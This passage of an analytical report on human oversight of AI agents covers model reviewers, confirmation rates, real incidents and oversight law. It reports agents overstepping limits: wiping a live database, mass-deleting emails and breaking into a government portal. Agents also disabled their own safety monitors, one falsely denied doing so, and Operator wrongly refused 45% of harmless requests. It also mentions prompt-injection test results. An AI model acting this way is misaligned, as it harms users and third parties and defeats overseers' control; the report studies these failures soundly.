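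Tests with artificial cases can hide such correlated errors because the agent did not choose the dangerous action. Anthropic's 52 overeager actions are better evidence because an agent proposed each one in a real session. The reviewer missed 17% of these, compared with 5.7% of the generated leaks. Shared mistakes would produce a higher miss rate on the real actions, but the two sets contain different kinds of action, so this comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from shared mistakes.

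Yang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of a shared failure, although missing information caused it rather than similar training. They also had nine models judge the same 227 actions under a common procedure. Without the added rules, the models missed between 29% and 87% of the unauthorised actions. A reviewer from another company might avoid some of the agent's mistakes, but it would not know the user's unstated limits either. Only the user knows those limits, which is an advantage of human approval if the user reads the request.

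A reviewer can also gain independent evidence by testing what a command does. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two cases in which auto mode allowed exactly the command the user had requested, but the command also caused damage. In one, a deployment tool overwrote a source file. In the other, a command for updating a database deleted three tables. The paper's reviewer first runs a command in a sandbox and reads a short report of its effects. The report revealed the damage in both cases, and the sandbox added about half a second to each command the reviewer allowed. Testing commands this way seems more promising than adding a second model with the same information, though it cannot reveal effects that occur only outside the sandbox.

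Errors can also be correlated across customers. Suppose 100 firms receive the same dangerous proposal, and each owner has an independent 14% chance of refusing it. At least one will almost certainly refuse and can warn the others. If all 100 firms instead use the same reviewer model, and it fails to recognize the danger, all of them may approve the proposal. The model would still prevent far more harm than the owners would on most days, but its failures could be larger and take longer to discover.

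### Responsibility and understanding

When a person approves a payment, it is clear who made the decision, even if that person barely looked. With a model reviewer, responsibility could fall on the user who gave the instruction, the employer that permitted auto mode, or the company that built the agent and the reviewer and made them the default. Vorwerck (2026) interviewed customers for Anthropic, and *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer at the software company Gusto as saying, "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." That is a sensible working rule for someone who chose auto mode and can inspect its work, but it is less fair to someone who never changed the default and did not know that the reviewer skips certain edits.

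Logs help establish what happened, but not who should pay for the damage. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes logs of users' requests, approval decisions and the results of each action. When security software raises an alert about Codex, another AI agent reads these logs and passes its analysis to the security team. People still investigate, but they rely partly on a model's summary.

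Model review also affects how well people understand the agent's work. According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three pull requests in the morning. He could see from them how the code had changed, but not necessarily what else the agent had done during the night. And if the reviewing model returns control to a person after 20 denials, that person has to judge a session they have not followed.

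Permission prompts were also a poor way to understand the work, since most show only a raw command and users approve nearly all of them. A developer who spends that time reading plans and finished code instead may understand more. It is unknown whether developers do this. Anthropic found that auto mode users on business subscriptions complete about 25% more pull requests, which suggests that they also have more to read.

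The customers in Vorwerck's interviews kept human review for the actions where they judged a mistake would matter most. The Nuro engineer checks code reviews himself before the agent sends them to colleagues. A manager at the healthcare company Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages, and the Gusto engineer checks each tool call when he works on live infrastructure. Anthropic chose these customers to promote its product, so they may be more careful than most.

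Such exceptions leave few requests for a person to read, particularly if routine work runs in a sandbox. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%. In OpenAI's example, about 93% of actions needed no review. The joinery firm could let its assistant work freely on copies of the accounts, use a model to check ordinary requests to leave the sandbox, and have the owner approve new payees and large payments.

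## Agents that decide for themselves when to ask

Auto mode and Auto-review use a second model to review an agent's actions before it takes them. Developers can also train the agent to recognise a consequential action and stop to ask the user. The agent usually has more information about its task than a reviewer does, and it can ask in plain language instead of showing a raw command. But an agent that has misunderstood what the user wants may not recognise that it needs to ask.

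### Ask, refuse or be watched

In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser through screenshots and a virtual mouse and keyboard. The *Operator System Card* (2025) says OpenAI sorted tasks and actions by how harmful they could be and how easy they were to reverse. Operator had to ask the user before finalising an action that changed something outside it, such as making a purchase or sending an email. It had to refuse some tasks, including bank transactions and share trading. On sensitive sites such as email services, it worked only in "watch mode", which paused it when the user became inactive or left the page.

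OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the same three limits for ChatGPT agent, Operator's successor, released that July. The new agent could also run code and connect to services such as Google Drive. The percentages show how often each agent did what it should in OpenAI's tests.

| Limit | Examples | Operator | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask first | Buying shoes, sending an email, deleting a calendar event | 92% | 91% |
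| Refuse | Transferring money between accounts | 94% | 89% |
| Work only while the user watches | Using a site where the user is logged in to email | Enforced by software | Enforced by software |

Under OpenAI's rules, a ChatGPT agent working for a joinery firm should ask the owner before it orders timber, and refuse to make a bank transfer. In OpenAI's tests, the agent asked in 91% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI considers this an underestimate because many of the apparent failures were scoring errors. Among the most critical actions, the agent asked before 100% of financial transactions and changes to permissions, and before 99.9% of high-stakes messages.

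Stronger models were not clearly better at deciding when to ask. OpenAI reported that Operator's confirmation rate rose from 92% to 94% when it moved to a stronger model, o3. A later system card gives 90.8% and 92.1% for the same two models, so differences of a point or two mean little. Refusals of high-stakes financial tasks fell from 98% for Operator with o3 to 89% for ChatGPT agent, although the agent might still have asked for confirmation before making a transfer it failed to refuse.

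These rates also leave out unnecessary questions. Caution can make an agent less useful. On a standard test, Operator wrongly refused 45% of harmless requests, compared with 10% for GPT-4o, the model it was built on.

### Does asking prevent the mistake?

OpenAI ran Operator's model without safeguards on 100 everyday tasks, such as shopping and managing email. The model made 13 errors, 8 of which a user could reverse within minutes. The other 5 were harder to reverse or possibly severe, and included an email sent to the wrong person and a medication reminder set for the wrong date.

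According to OpenAI, confirmations reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. Operator asked for confirmation in a similar share of cases, so OpenAI seems to assume that users catch nearly every mistake they are asked about. The studies of permission prompts make this doubtful. Suppose an agent would make 50 serious mistakes without confirmations, and it asks the user before 92% of them. If users catch all of those, 4 mistakes remain. If they catch 60%, as people did in Yan's study of everyday tasks, about 22 remain. If they catch 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, about 44 remain.

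Operator's questions were easier to understand than shell commands, so the middle figure is probably the most realistic. A question such as "Shall I send this to Anna?" also shows the user the detail most likely to be wrong. "Shall I add this reminder?" is less helpful, because the user has to check the date.

Prompt injection is another difficulty. In visual browsing tests, ChatGPT agent ignored irrelevant instructions 95% of the time, up from 89% for Operator with o3. But it resisted only 67% of attacks that tried to make it fetch and leak private data, down from 75%. These figures exclude the effect of separate monitors that OpenAI added. Watch mode helps against such attacks because it relies on the user, rather than the agent, to notice them.

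### Agents that work while the user is away

Watch mode is hard to combine with later products. In April 2026, OpenAI introduced workspace agents, which run in the cloud for a whole team and "ask for approval when needed". In September it announced dots, personal agents that keep working after the user closes the chat. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that each dot runs on a separate cloud computer with a web browser, and that plugins link it to over 4,000 apps. Dots ask for approval before sensitive actions.

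On 2 December OpenAI made dots available to ChatGPT Plus subscribers as well as those on more expensive plans. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) adds that dots can now sign in to websites using a password manager, and that American Plus users can make purchases inside ChatGPT if they approve them.

Confirmation therefore remained after the change, but a dot could not do its job if it paused whenever the user left. OpenAI also launched ChatGPT agent with its memory turned off so that attackers could not extract data from it, whereas *Vibe Check* (Shipper, 2026) describes dots as persistent agents that retain context. Pausing the agent and turning off its memory did not rely on its judgement, so always-on agents, which lack these limits, depend more on their own judgement. The confirmation rates in the two system cards come from 2025 and describe agents with fewer connections and no memory, so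 they may not apply to always-on agents.

An agent working alone also has to decide what to do when nobody answers its questions. If it asks one at 2 a.m., it will often have to choose between waiting, doing something else and guessing. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry records that the agent could sometimes go ahead if the user did not give feedback. Going ahead without an answer is sensible when the question is about the colour of a chart, but dangerous when it is about a payment.

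OpenAI sells businesses a product called Presence that takes some of these decisions away from the agent. The company that deploys the agent decides what the agent can do, when it needs approval and when a person takes over. The agent receives only the access its job requires.

### Written rules on scope and irreversible steps

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish general rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec says a model should work within an agreed scope of autonomy, which covers the sub-goals it may pursue, the side effects it may cause and what it may spend. The scope should also include a point at which work stops unless someone renews it. The model should not do anything with potentially harmful or expensive side effects unless the scope explicitly allows it. If it is unsure whether a side effect is acceptable, it should pause when pausing would do little harm compared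 with the risk. If it has to continue, it should prefer steps that are easy to reverse, such as copying a file before editing it.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement. It encourages Claude to keep working productively while it waits for an answer, or to make choices that people can see and reverse, because waiting can waste a lot of time on a long task. But it asks for special caution before a destructive action, because a pause is most likely to be worthwhile then. Claude should also avoid high-stakes actions that the people it works for have prohibited, or would prohibit if asked.

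Both documents loosely resemble Horvitz's calculation, since they weigh the burden of asking a question against the harm of an unwanted action. The constitution's test of what people *would* prohibit covers more than the user's instructions, which helps if nobody thought to state a rule, but it requires the model to guess. Yang and colleagues' experiment, in which agents broke rules that the request had never mentioned, shows how often such guesses can be wrong.

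Some evidence suggests that this kind of training has an effect. Anthropic found that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. This finding does not show whether the model asks at the right moments.

### A database and an inbox

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but it ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

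The agent wrote that it had panicked when its queries returned nothing. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but it is plausible that the agent saw a fault and misjudged how much damage its fix could do. The freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and the agent had the access needed to violate it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, and the company began automatically separating development databases from live ones. It also worked on a mode that would let the agent plan and discuss without changing anything.

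The second case involved OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and control through messaging apps. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until told to. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but on the real inbox the agent started deleting emails in bulk. Yue sent messages from a phone telling it to stop, but it continued until Yue reached the computer and stopped it.

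According to Yue, the large inbox filled the model's context, the text it can take into account at one time, so the software compressed the earlier conversation and the instruction to wait was lost. The agent later saved the rule in its memory file, which makes the rule harder to lose, but it is still only an instruction. Yue's attempts to stop the agent failed for a similar reason, because a message saying "stop" works only if the agent reads it and obeys. A control that ended the program would have worked whatever the agent did.

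### The Medicare portal

OpenAI's own agents caused a more serious incident in June 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from documents released to the Australian parliament. An internal agent without the usual safeguards of public models was assigned to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which is responsible for the Medicare health scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

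OpenAI told the agency that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. It found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or deleted anything. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

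The response to the breach was slow. The breach happened on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after a retrospective review, but did not email Services Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an address for tips from the public, and nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. Services Australia was working on securing the portal by 14 September, but the prime minister's office did not hear about the breach until nine days after the email. OpenAI apologised for both the breach and its slow response, as ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports.

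A research task does not normally include permission to break into a server, so the agent exceeded its authority. It had already failed to get non-public data elsewhere and then tried another target, which makes an innocent misunderstanding less likely. No technical barrier stopped it. OpenAI has since cut its frontier training off from the live internet.

The breach was one of a series of disclosed incidents. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes six reports that OpenAI published in September under a new disclosure framework. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) covers four more, published in October. OpenAI rated two of those four incidents as critical but, according to the article, did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. By October, OpenAI had published 19 cases.

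### Agents that weakened safety monitoring

On 20 October OpenAI described two agents that had disabled or weakened its safety monitoring earlier that month while doing internal coding work. At least one of them may have read a routine instruction as permission to do so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one agent later denied what it had done. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had seen several other cases in which agents started software with monitoring switched off.

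If an agent did misread its instruction, the mistake was like the joinery firm's assistant turning off the bank's fraud alerts because the owner asked for a quiet afternoon. Read literally, the request arguably covers the alerts, but no sensible employee would read it that way. The main harm was that the monitoring could no longer catch anything else the agents did.

OpenAI could not say whether the agents had followed instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring. The false denial makes evasion harder to dismiss, but the denial could also have been a mistake, because agents sometimes lose track of what they have done. Either way, the programmer could not rely on the agent's answer and needed a record that the agent could not alter.

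### Better questions or less access?

These incidents involve different failures, and each has its own remedy.

| Incident | Main failure | Stricter rule about asking | Reduced access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit database | Agent ignored a freeze, probably misjudging severity | Little help, since the freeze already banned changes | No ability to change the live database |
| OpenClaw inbox | Agent's software lost the instruction | Helps only if the mail software enforces it | Permission to read and label emails, but not delete them |
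| Medicare portal | Agent exceeded its authority | Unlikely to help | No open internet access |
| Safety monitoring | Unexplained, though an agent may have read too much into an instruction | Might help if an agent honestly misread an instruction | Monitoring that the agent cannot change |

In all four cases, the agent was technically able to do what it should not have done. This is partly because an agent that ignores an instruction but cannot act on its mistake rarely makes the news. The cases still show that the instructions alone were weak protection. Lemkin and Yue had already set the strictest possible threshold by telling their agents to do nothing without permission, so firmer wording would probably have achieved little.

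A stricter threshold is more useful for the ordinary mistakes in Operator's tests. An agent about to email the wrong person can usually tell that it is about to send an email, so it can ask first, and the user may notice the wrong name. The medication reminder is harder to catch because reminders are normally harmless, so the agent would have to recognise that this one concerned someone's health. A rule to confirm anything medical could prevent that mistake without reducing the agent's access.

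Software can also enforce a threshold, which combines the two approaches. If Yue's mail program had held each deletion until a person approved it, the lost instruction would not have mattered. Approval only helps if the person can check the request, though, which is hard when it covers 500 emails. Moving the emails to a folder for 30 days would probably have been better, since Yue could then have restored any the agent chose wrongly.

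Reduced access is especially attractive for monitoring because, if an agent cannot change its monitor, OpenAI does not have to find out whether the agent was overzealous or evasive. Elsewhere, the same measure would prevent useful work. An agent that cannot reach the live database cannot repair it in an emergency, and one without internet access cannot research medical spending from current sources. An agent limited to approved sites or saved copies could still do the research, but it would miss some information.

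### How rare are these incidents?

One might object that these failures are very rare given how much people use agents. The review that found the Medicare breach examined "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". If there were two billion runs, and all 19 published cases came from them, the rate would be about one in 100 million. People also delete the wrong files and email the wrong customers, so an agent could make serious mistakes and still be safer than the employee who would otherwise do the work.

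This objection is a good reason not to infer a high failure rate from a few vivid stories. But the figure of one in 100 million is almost meaningless as a measure of safety, because most of those runs probably gave the agent no opportunity to harm anyone outside. Suppose one run in 1,000 had access to outside systems, and the agent met a barrier such as a login page in one in 100 of those. That would leave 20,000 relevant runs, and 19 incidents among them would be a rate of about one in 1,000.

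The number of incidents is also uncertain. It includes only cases that OpenAI found and published, and a count made in July would have missed the Medicare breach. Private users have little reason to report a deleted inbox, although Yue did. For Operator's early test, the total number of tasks is known, and 5 out of 100 had serious or hard-to-reverse errors. However, with such a small sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%, and the model is nearly two years old and was tested without safeguards.

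To provide better data, a company could start by publishing the number of consequential actions of each type, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. For each type, it could also publish how often the agent asked, how often the user refused, and how much harm followed when the agent went ahead. It would also need to audit a random sample of the actions the agent took without asking, because user reports miss errors that nobody noticed. As with the LookOut thresholds, rare harms require a large sample. Showing that the rate of serious cases is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 actions without one. Auditing employees' work in the same way would show whether agents are safer than the people they replace.

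These figures should be broken down by model, because the rate of harm has to fall quickly to keep total harm from rising. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* reports that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. If agent work doubled and the rate of serious incidents fell by a third, the number of serious incidents would still rise by a third.

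## Legal duties of human oversight: the EU, Singapore and US weapons policy

In the cases so far, companies and users mostly decided for themselves when an agent needed human review, but governments have started to set rules too. The European Union's AI Act is a law that binds companies and public bodies. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI is voluntary guidance for organisations that use agents. Directive 3000.09 is the US Department of Defense's internal policy on autonomous weapons.

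| | EU AI Act | Singapore framework | US Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers human involvement | The system's purpose, such as scoring people for loans | The type of action, such as an irreversible one | The use of force by an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon |
| What the person must be able to do | Understand, override and stop the system | Approve or refuse at set checkpoints | Exercise "appropriate" judgement over the use of force |
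| Who is responsible | The provider that builds the system and the deployer that uses it | The organisation, which divides duties among staff and suppliers | Commanders, operators and the officials who approve the weapon |
| How compliance is shown | Conformity with the Act's requirements, eventually through technical standards | Tests, logs and audits, with no legal standard | Testing, legal review and, for some weapons, senior approval |

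### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, covers only "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or denies people loans.

Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) reports the European Commission's view that a high-risk system stays high-risk whether or not a person is involved, so a company can't change the classification by having a person make the final decision. This seems right, because otherwise any vendor could avoid the rules by adding an "approve" button. However, the guidance is a draft, and the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) note that such guidelines are not binding.

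Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them in, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

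- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button, or something similar, that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision, and it sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A provider must enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. A warning in the manual might be enough to do this, but people can know about a bias and still have it. Anthropic's paid testers approved 86% of dangerous commands, although they had full power to refuse them.

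The requirement to stop in a safe state is more concrete. An agent that halts halfway through moving customer records between two databases may leave both unusable, so the provider has to plan for interruptions. A stop button that sends the agent a message, as Summer Yue did when she tried to stop OpenClaw, would be hard to defend as compliant.

The strictest rule covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. For example, if a system produced 1,000 false matches and each checker wrongly confirmed 20% of those they saw, one checker would let 200 through and two independent checkers only 40. But 100 would get through if the second checker repeated half of the first one's mistakes, perhaps because both were looking at the same blurred photograph.

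The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match can be especially harmful in these areas because it can lead to an arrest or a refused asylum claim.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk. Responsibility therefore falls more on organisations than on the individual overseer, although the Act lets each deployer decide how much time the overseer gets for each case.

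### What applies in December 2026

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. National Law Review reports that the EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026. The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk uses (Annex III of the Act) and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (Annex I), according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

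Several other parts of the Act do apply. The first prohibitions took effect in February 2025, the duties of providers of general-purpose models in August 2025, and transparency rules in August 2026. On 2 December 2026 the EU added a ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) weakened this duty, and organisations now have to take measures to support the development of that literacy.

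One reason for the delay is that providers still have no agreed way to show compliance. The Act presumes that a system meets a requirement if it conforms to the relevant harmonised standard, an official technical specification. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, says the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. National authorities have begun to offer advice, such as the *Human oversight guideline* from Spain's AESIA, but following it does not create the same legal presumption. A standard for Article 14 could still require providers to measure how often overseers catch errors, which would clarify much of what the article leaves vague.

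The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that agents are not a separate category because the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models are broad enough to cover them. An agent with a high-risk purpose will have to meet the high-risk rules once those rules take effect. A model's autonomy and use of tools can also count towards classifying it as posing "systemic risk", which brings extra duties for its provider. The Commission calls these views preliminary. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*, reported that the EU lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky had warned that the current definition might not capture agents' autonomous actions.

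Even if the definition is broad enough, classifying systems by purpose works poorly for agents. The joinery firm's assistant is not high-risk when it pays invoices, however large they are. If the owner asks it to rank job applicants, it enters a high-risk area. The Act would then regulate the ranking but still not cover a mistaken £40,000 payment.

### Singapore's checkpoints

Singapore's framework for AI agents has four parts, according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement by the country's digital ministry (MDDI). Organisations should first choose suitable tasks and limit the agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data. They should then define checkpoints at which a person must approve the agent's actions, add technical controls such as testing and lists of permitted services, and give users the information and training they need.

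The order matters because an organisation needs no checkpoint for a tool it withholds. For each tool it adds, it has to decide which actions a human must approve.

The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) sets out research priorities and practices for managing agents. It reports that the framework identifies four triggers for approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour and boundaries that users define. The first two correspond to severity and reversibility. The outlier trigger covers cases that a fixed list of actions would miss. One £450 payment might be routine, but thirty in one night would be unusual for a firm that normally makes five.

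Singapore's framework mostly leaves organisations to assign responsibility themselves. Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* describes how they should divide duties among decision-makers, product teams and security staff, and use contracts to set suppliers' obligations. CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* adds that human involvement should increase with the complexity of the task. This is a sensible aim, but in Anthropic's usage data people were involved less often in complex tasks than in simple ones.

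The framework also recommends regular audits and real-time monitoring, in addition to checkpoints, to counter automation bias. The regulator behind it, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes this bias as a tendency to over-trust a system that "has performed reliably in the past", according to Computer Weekly. But the framework is voluntary guidance, so no organisation has to adopt these measures, and a customer harmed by an agent cannot sue under it.

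### Autonomy that an agent has to earn

The Singapore Consensus accepts, in its principle on human oversight, that people will be unable to approve every action as agents carry out longer and more complex tasks. It recommends requiring human decisions at defined points, chosen according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and combining them with monitoring, batch reviews and oversight by other AI systems. The organisation can relax its approval requirements if an agent proves reliable.

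How much proof this takes depends heavily on the action. Under the break-even formula from the LookOut calculation, an owner who spends £2 on each check and catches 80% of wrong payments should keep checking £100 payments if more than one in 40 is wrong. About 120 payments without an error would show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below that threshold. For £40,000 payments the threshold is one in 16,000, and the firm would need about 48,000 payments without an error. The assistant could qualify to make small payments without checks within months, but it would probably never make enough large payments to qualify for those.

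The agent's record also has to come from outcomes, because an inattentive owner will approve mistakes and so make the agent look more reliable than it is. Suppose the owner approved 999 payments and refused one that was wrong. If the owner catches every mistake, about one payment in 1,000 is wrong. If the owner catches only 13.6% of mistakes, as Anthropic's testers did, the best estimate is about seven in 1,000.

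An agent's past record is a weaker guide to its behavior once its vendor has replaced the underlying model, so some approvals should be required again after an update. The principle would also be unsafe for an agent that behaves well in order to gain freedom. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues explicitly exclude agents that effectively pursue misaligned goals while working as built.

### A rejected loan application

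Suppose a bank in the EU uses an agent that reads applications for personal loans, checks credit files and rejects applicants who seem unlikely to repay. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page treats a system that scores a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, even if it only supports someone else's decision. A chatbot that helps people fill in the form is not high-risk, and neither is a system that only values a house as collateral. The category covers natural persons, so it includes an agent that assesses a business owner's application for a personal loan, but not one that handles only loans to limited companies.

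The bank is a deployer if it buys a finished credit-scoring system. If it builds the agent itself to score credit, then according to Data Protection Report it also becomes the provider and has to design the oversight as well as staff it.

From December 2027, the bank will have to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system, and to give its loan officers the training and authority to overturn the agent's decisions. Rejected applicants will be able to ask for an explanation of the main elements of the decision. The bank will not have to check every rejection before sending the letter.

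Applicants already have some protection under other laws. The EU's data protection regulation restricts decisions that have significant effects and are based solely on automated processing. When it allows such decisions because of a contract or the person's consent, that person has a right to human intervention and can contest the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. A newer consumer credit directive is due to give borrowers a right to human review of automated lending assessments from 20 November 2026.

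A bank that followed Singapore's framework would begin by removing the agent's ability to send letters or update credit records. The agent would draft a decision, and a loan officer would approve it at a checkpoint. A rejection is high-stakes, and it can be irreversible in practice if the applicant loses a house while waiting for an appeal. The bank could also pause the agent if its rejection rate suddenly rose from 40% to 60%, which would count as outlier behaviour.

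Reviewing every rejection may correct fewer mistakes than reviewing only complaints. Suppose the agent rejects 400 loan applicants a month, 40 of them wrongly. An officer who reviews every rejection and catches 15% of the mistakes corrects 6. Suppose the officer instead reviews only the rejections that applicants contest. If 60 people contest, including 20 of the 40 wrongly rejected, and bring documents that the agent never saw, the officer might correct 60% of those 20 mistakes. Then 12 people would get their loans after 60 reviews instead of 400. However, the 20 wrongly rejected applicants who never complained would remain rejected, and they may be the people with the least time or confidence to argue with a bank. Reviewing a random sample of uncontested rejections would show whether wrongly rejected applicants are failing to complain.

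### Human judgement over weapons

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The directive does not ban such weapons or require a person to approve each shot. American officials have said that the appropriate level of judgment varies with the weapon and the situation, and that this judgment concerns how, when, where and why to use a weapon more than manual control over it.

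Under US policy, most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Among other things, the officials consider whether the weapon can complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't do so during an attack, it must stop or request an operator's input before continuing. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but not the legal review.

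Some weapons are exempt. The most important exemption covers systems that defend a crewed ship or an occupied base against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target only equipment, such as incoming missiles.

This exemption exists because of speed. A missile flying at 700 metres per second that appears 21 kilometres from a ship will arrive in 30 seconds. If the ship's defences need 10 seconds to intercept it, the crew has 20 seconds to decide, or two seconds per missile if ten arrive together. Volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment needed a median of 16 seconds to judge a single office request.

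Nobody can usefully approve each shot at that pace, so the important human decision comes earlier, when the commander decides whether to switch on the automatic mode, in which direction, against which kinds of target and for how long. Like a standing permission for an agent, this one decision authorises many actions whose details nobody knows yet. It can be a good decision if the area contains only missiles, but if an airliner might enter, someone has to notice the change and switch the system off in time.

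A person who makes the final decision can still fail to catch a system's error. In the 2003 Iraq war, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed its two crew. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile. The operators could veto the decision to fire, but they had about a minute to decide and very little independent evidence with which to check the classification.

The word "appropriate" lets one policy cover both a ship's last-resort defensive gun and a drone that searches for targets over several hours. It also makes the policy hard to violate, because the department that wants the weapon decides what is appropriate. The Pentagon conducts the reviews internally, and outsiders learn little about them beyond what it reports to Congress.

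### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute of early 2026 was about contracts, and it began while the 2023 version of the directive was still in force. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its contracts for AI services. Anthropic, whose models the military already used, refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to run weapons without human involvement, but did not rule out such weapons in the future.

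The Pentagon said it had no interest in using AI for either purpose, but insisted on access for all lawful purposes. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while the case proceeded.

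The Pentagon had a reasonable point that elected governments answer for the use of force, and that a supplier able to veto operations would have power without that accountability. But Anthropic's weapons restriction concerned reliability, which a developer may understand better than its customer. "Any lawful use" also gives little protection, since autonomous weapons can be lawful and the directive permits them after review.

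OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time. Its published wording bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. That clause may exclude less than it appears to, because the directive requires "appropriate" human judgement rather than control and does not specify how much. OpenAI also restricted its models to the cloud, which makes it harder to build them into a weapon. The cloud restriction is probably the stronger limit, because it does not depend on how anyone interprets "appropriate".

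### Green's objection to oversight mandates

All three instruments are based on the assumption that people can provide the required oversight. Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, challenged this assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 policies from around the world. He found that most relied on people to correct an algorithm's mistakes, but the research he reviewed showed that people often defer to bad advice, reject good advice and cannot judge which they are doing.

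Green argued that such mandates can therefore be worse than useless. A promise that an official will check the results lets an agency adopt a flawed algorithm it could not otherwise justify. When the system harms someone, the blame falls on that official, who had little chance of preventing it, rather than on the agency that bought the system or the company that sold it. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a forum post, similarly argues that Article 14 relies on human oversight without evidence that such oversight works.

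Green proposed replacing human oversight with institutional oversight, in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public could then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only after democratic approval. Companies' reviews of whole models before release follow a similar order, but the companies approve their own products.

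One reply is that people perform some oversight roles much better than others. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, reviewers stopped far more unsafe actions when the prompt explained an action's effects. This is a good reason not to abandon human review, but it also supports Green's first stage, because nobody could have known which prompt worked without testing it.

Another reply is that human oversight has purposes besides accuracy. A rejected borrower may want someone to listen, consider unusual circumstances and take responsibility for the decision. That has value even if the reviewer makes as many mistakes as the algorithm, but only if they have the time and authority to change the decision. Defenders of Article 14 can also point out that the law sets other requirements, including accuracy and risk management, so a provider cannot legally use a human overseer to excuse a system that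 fails them.

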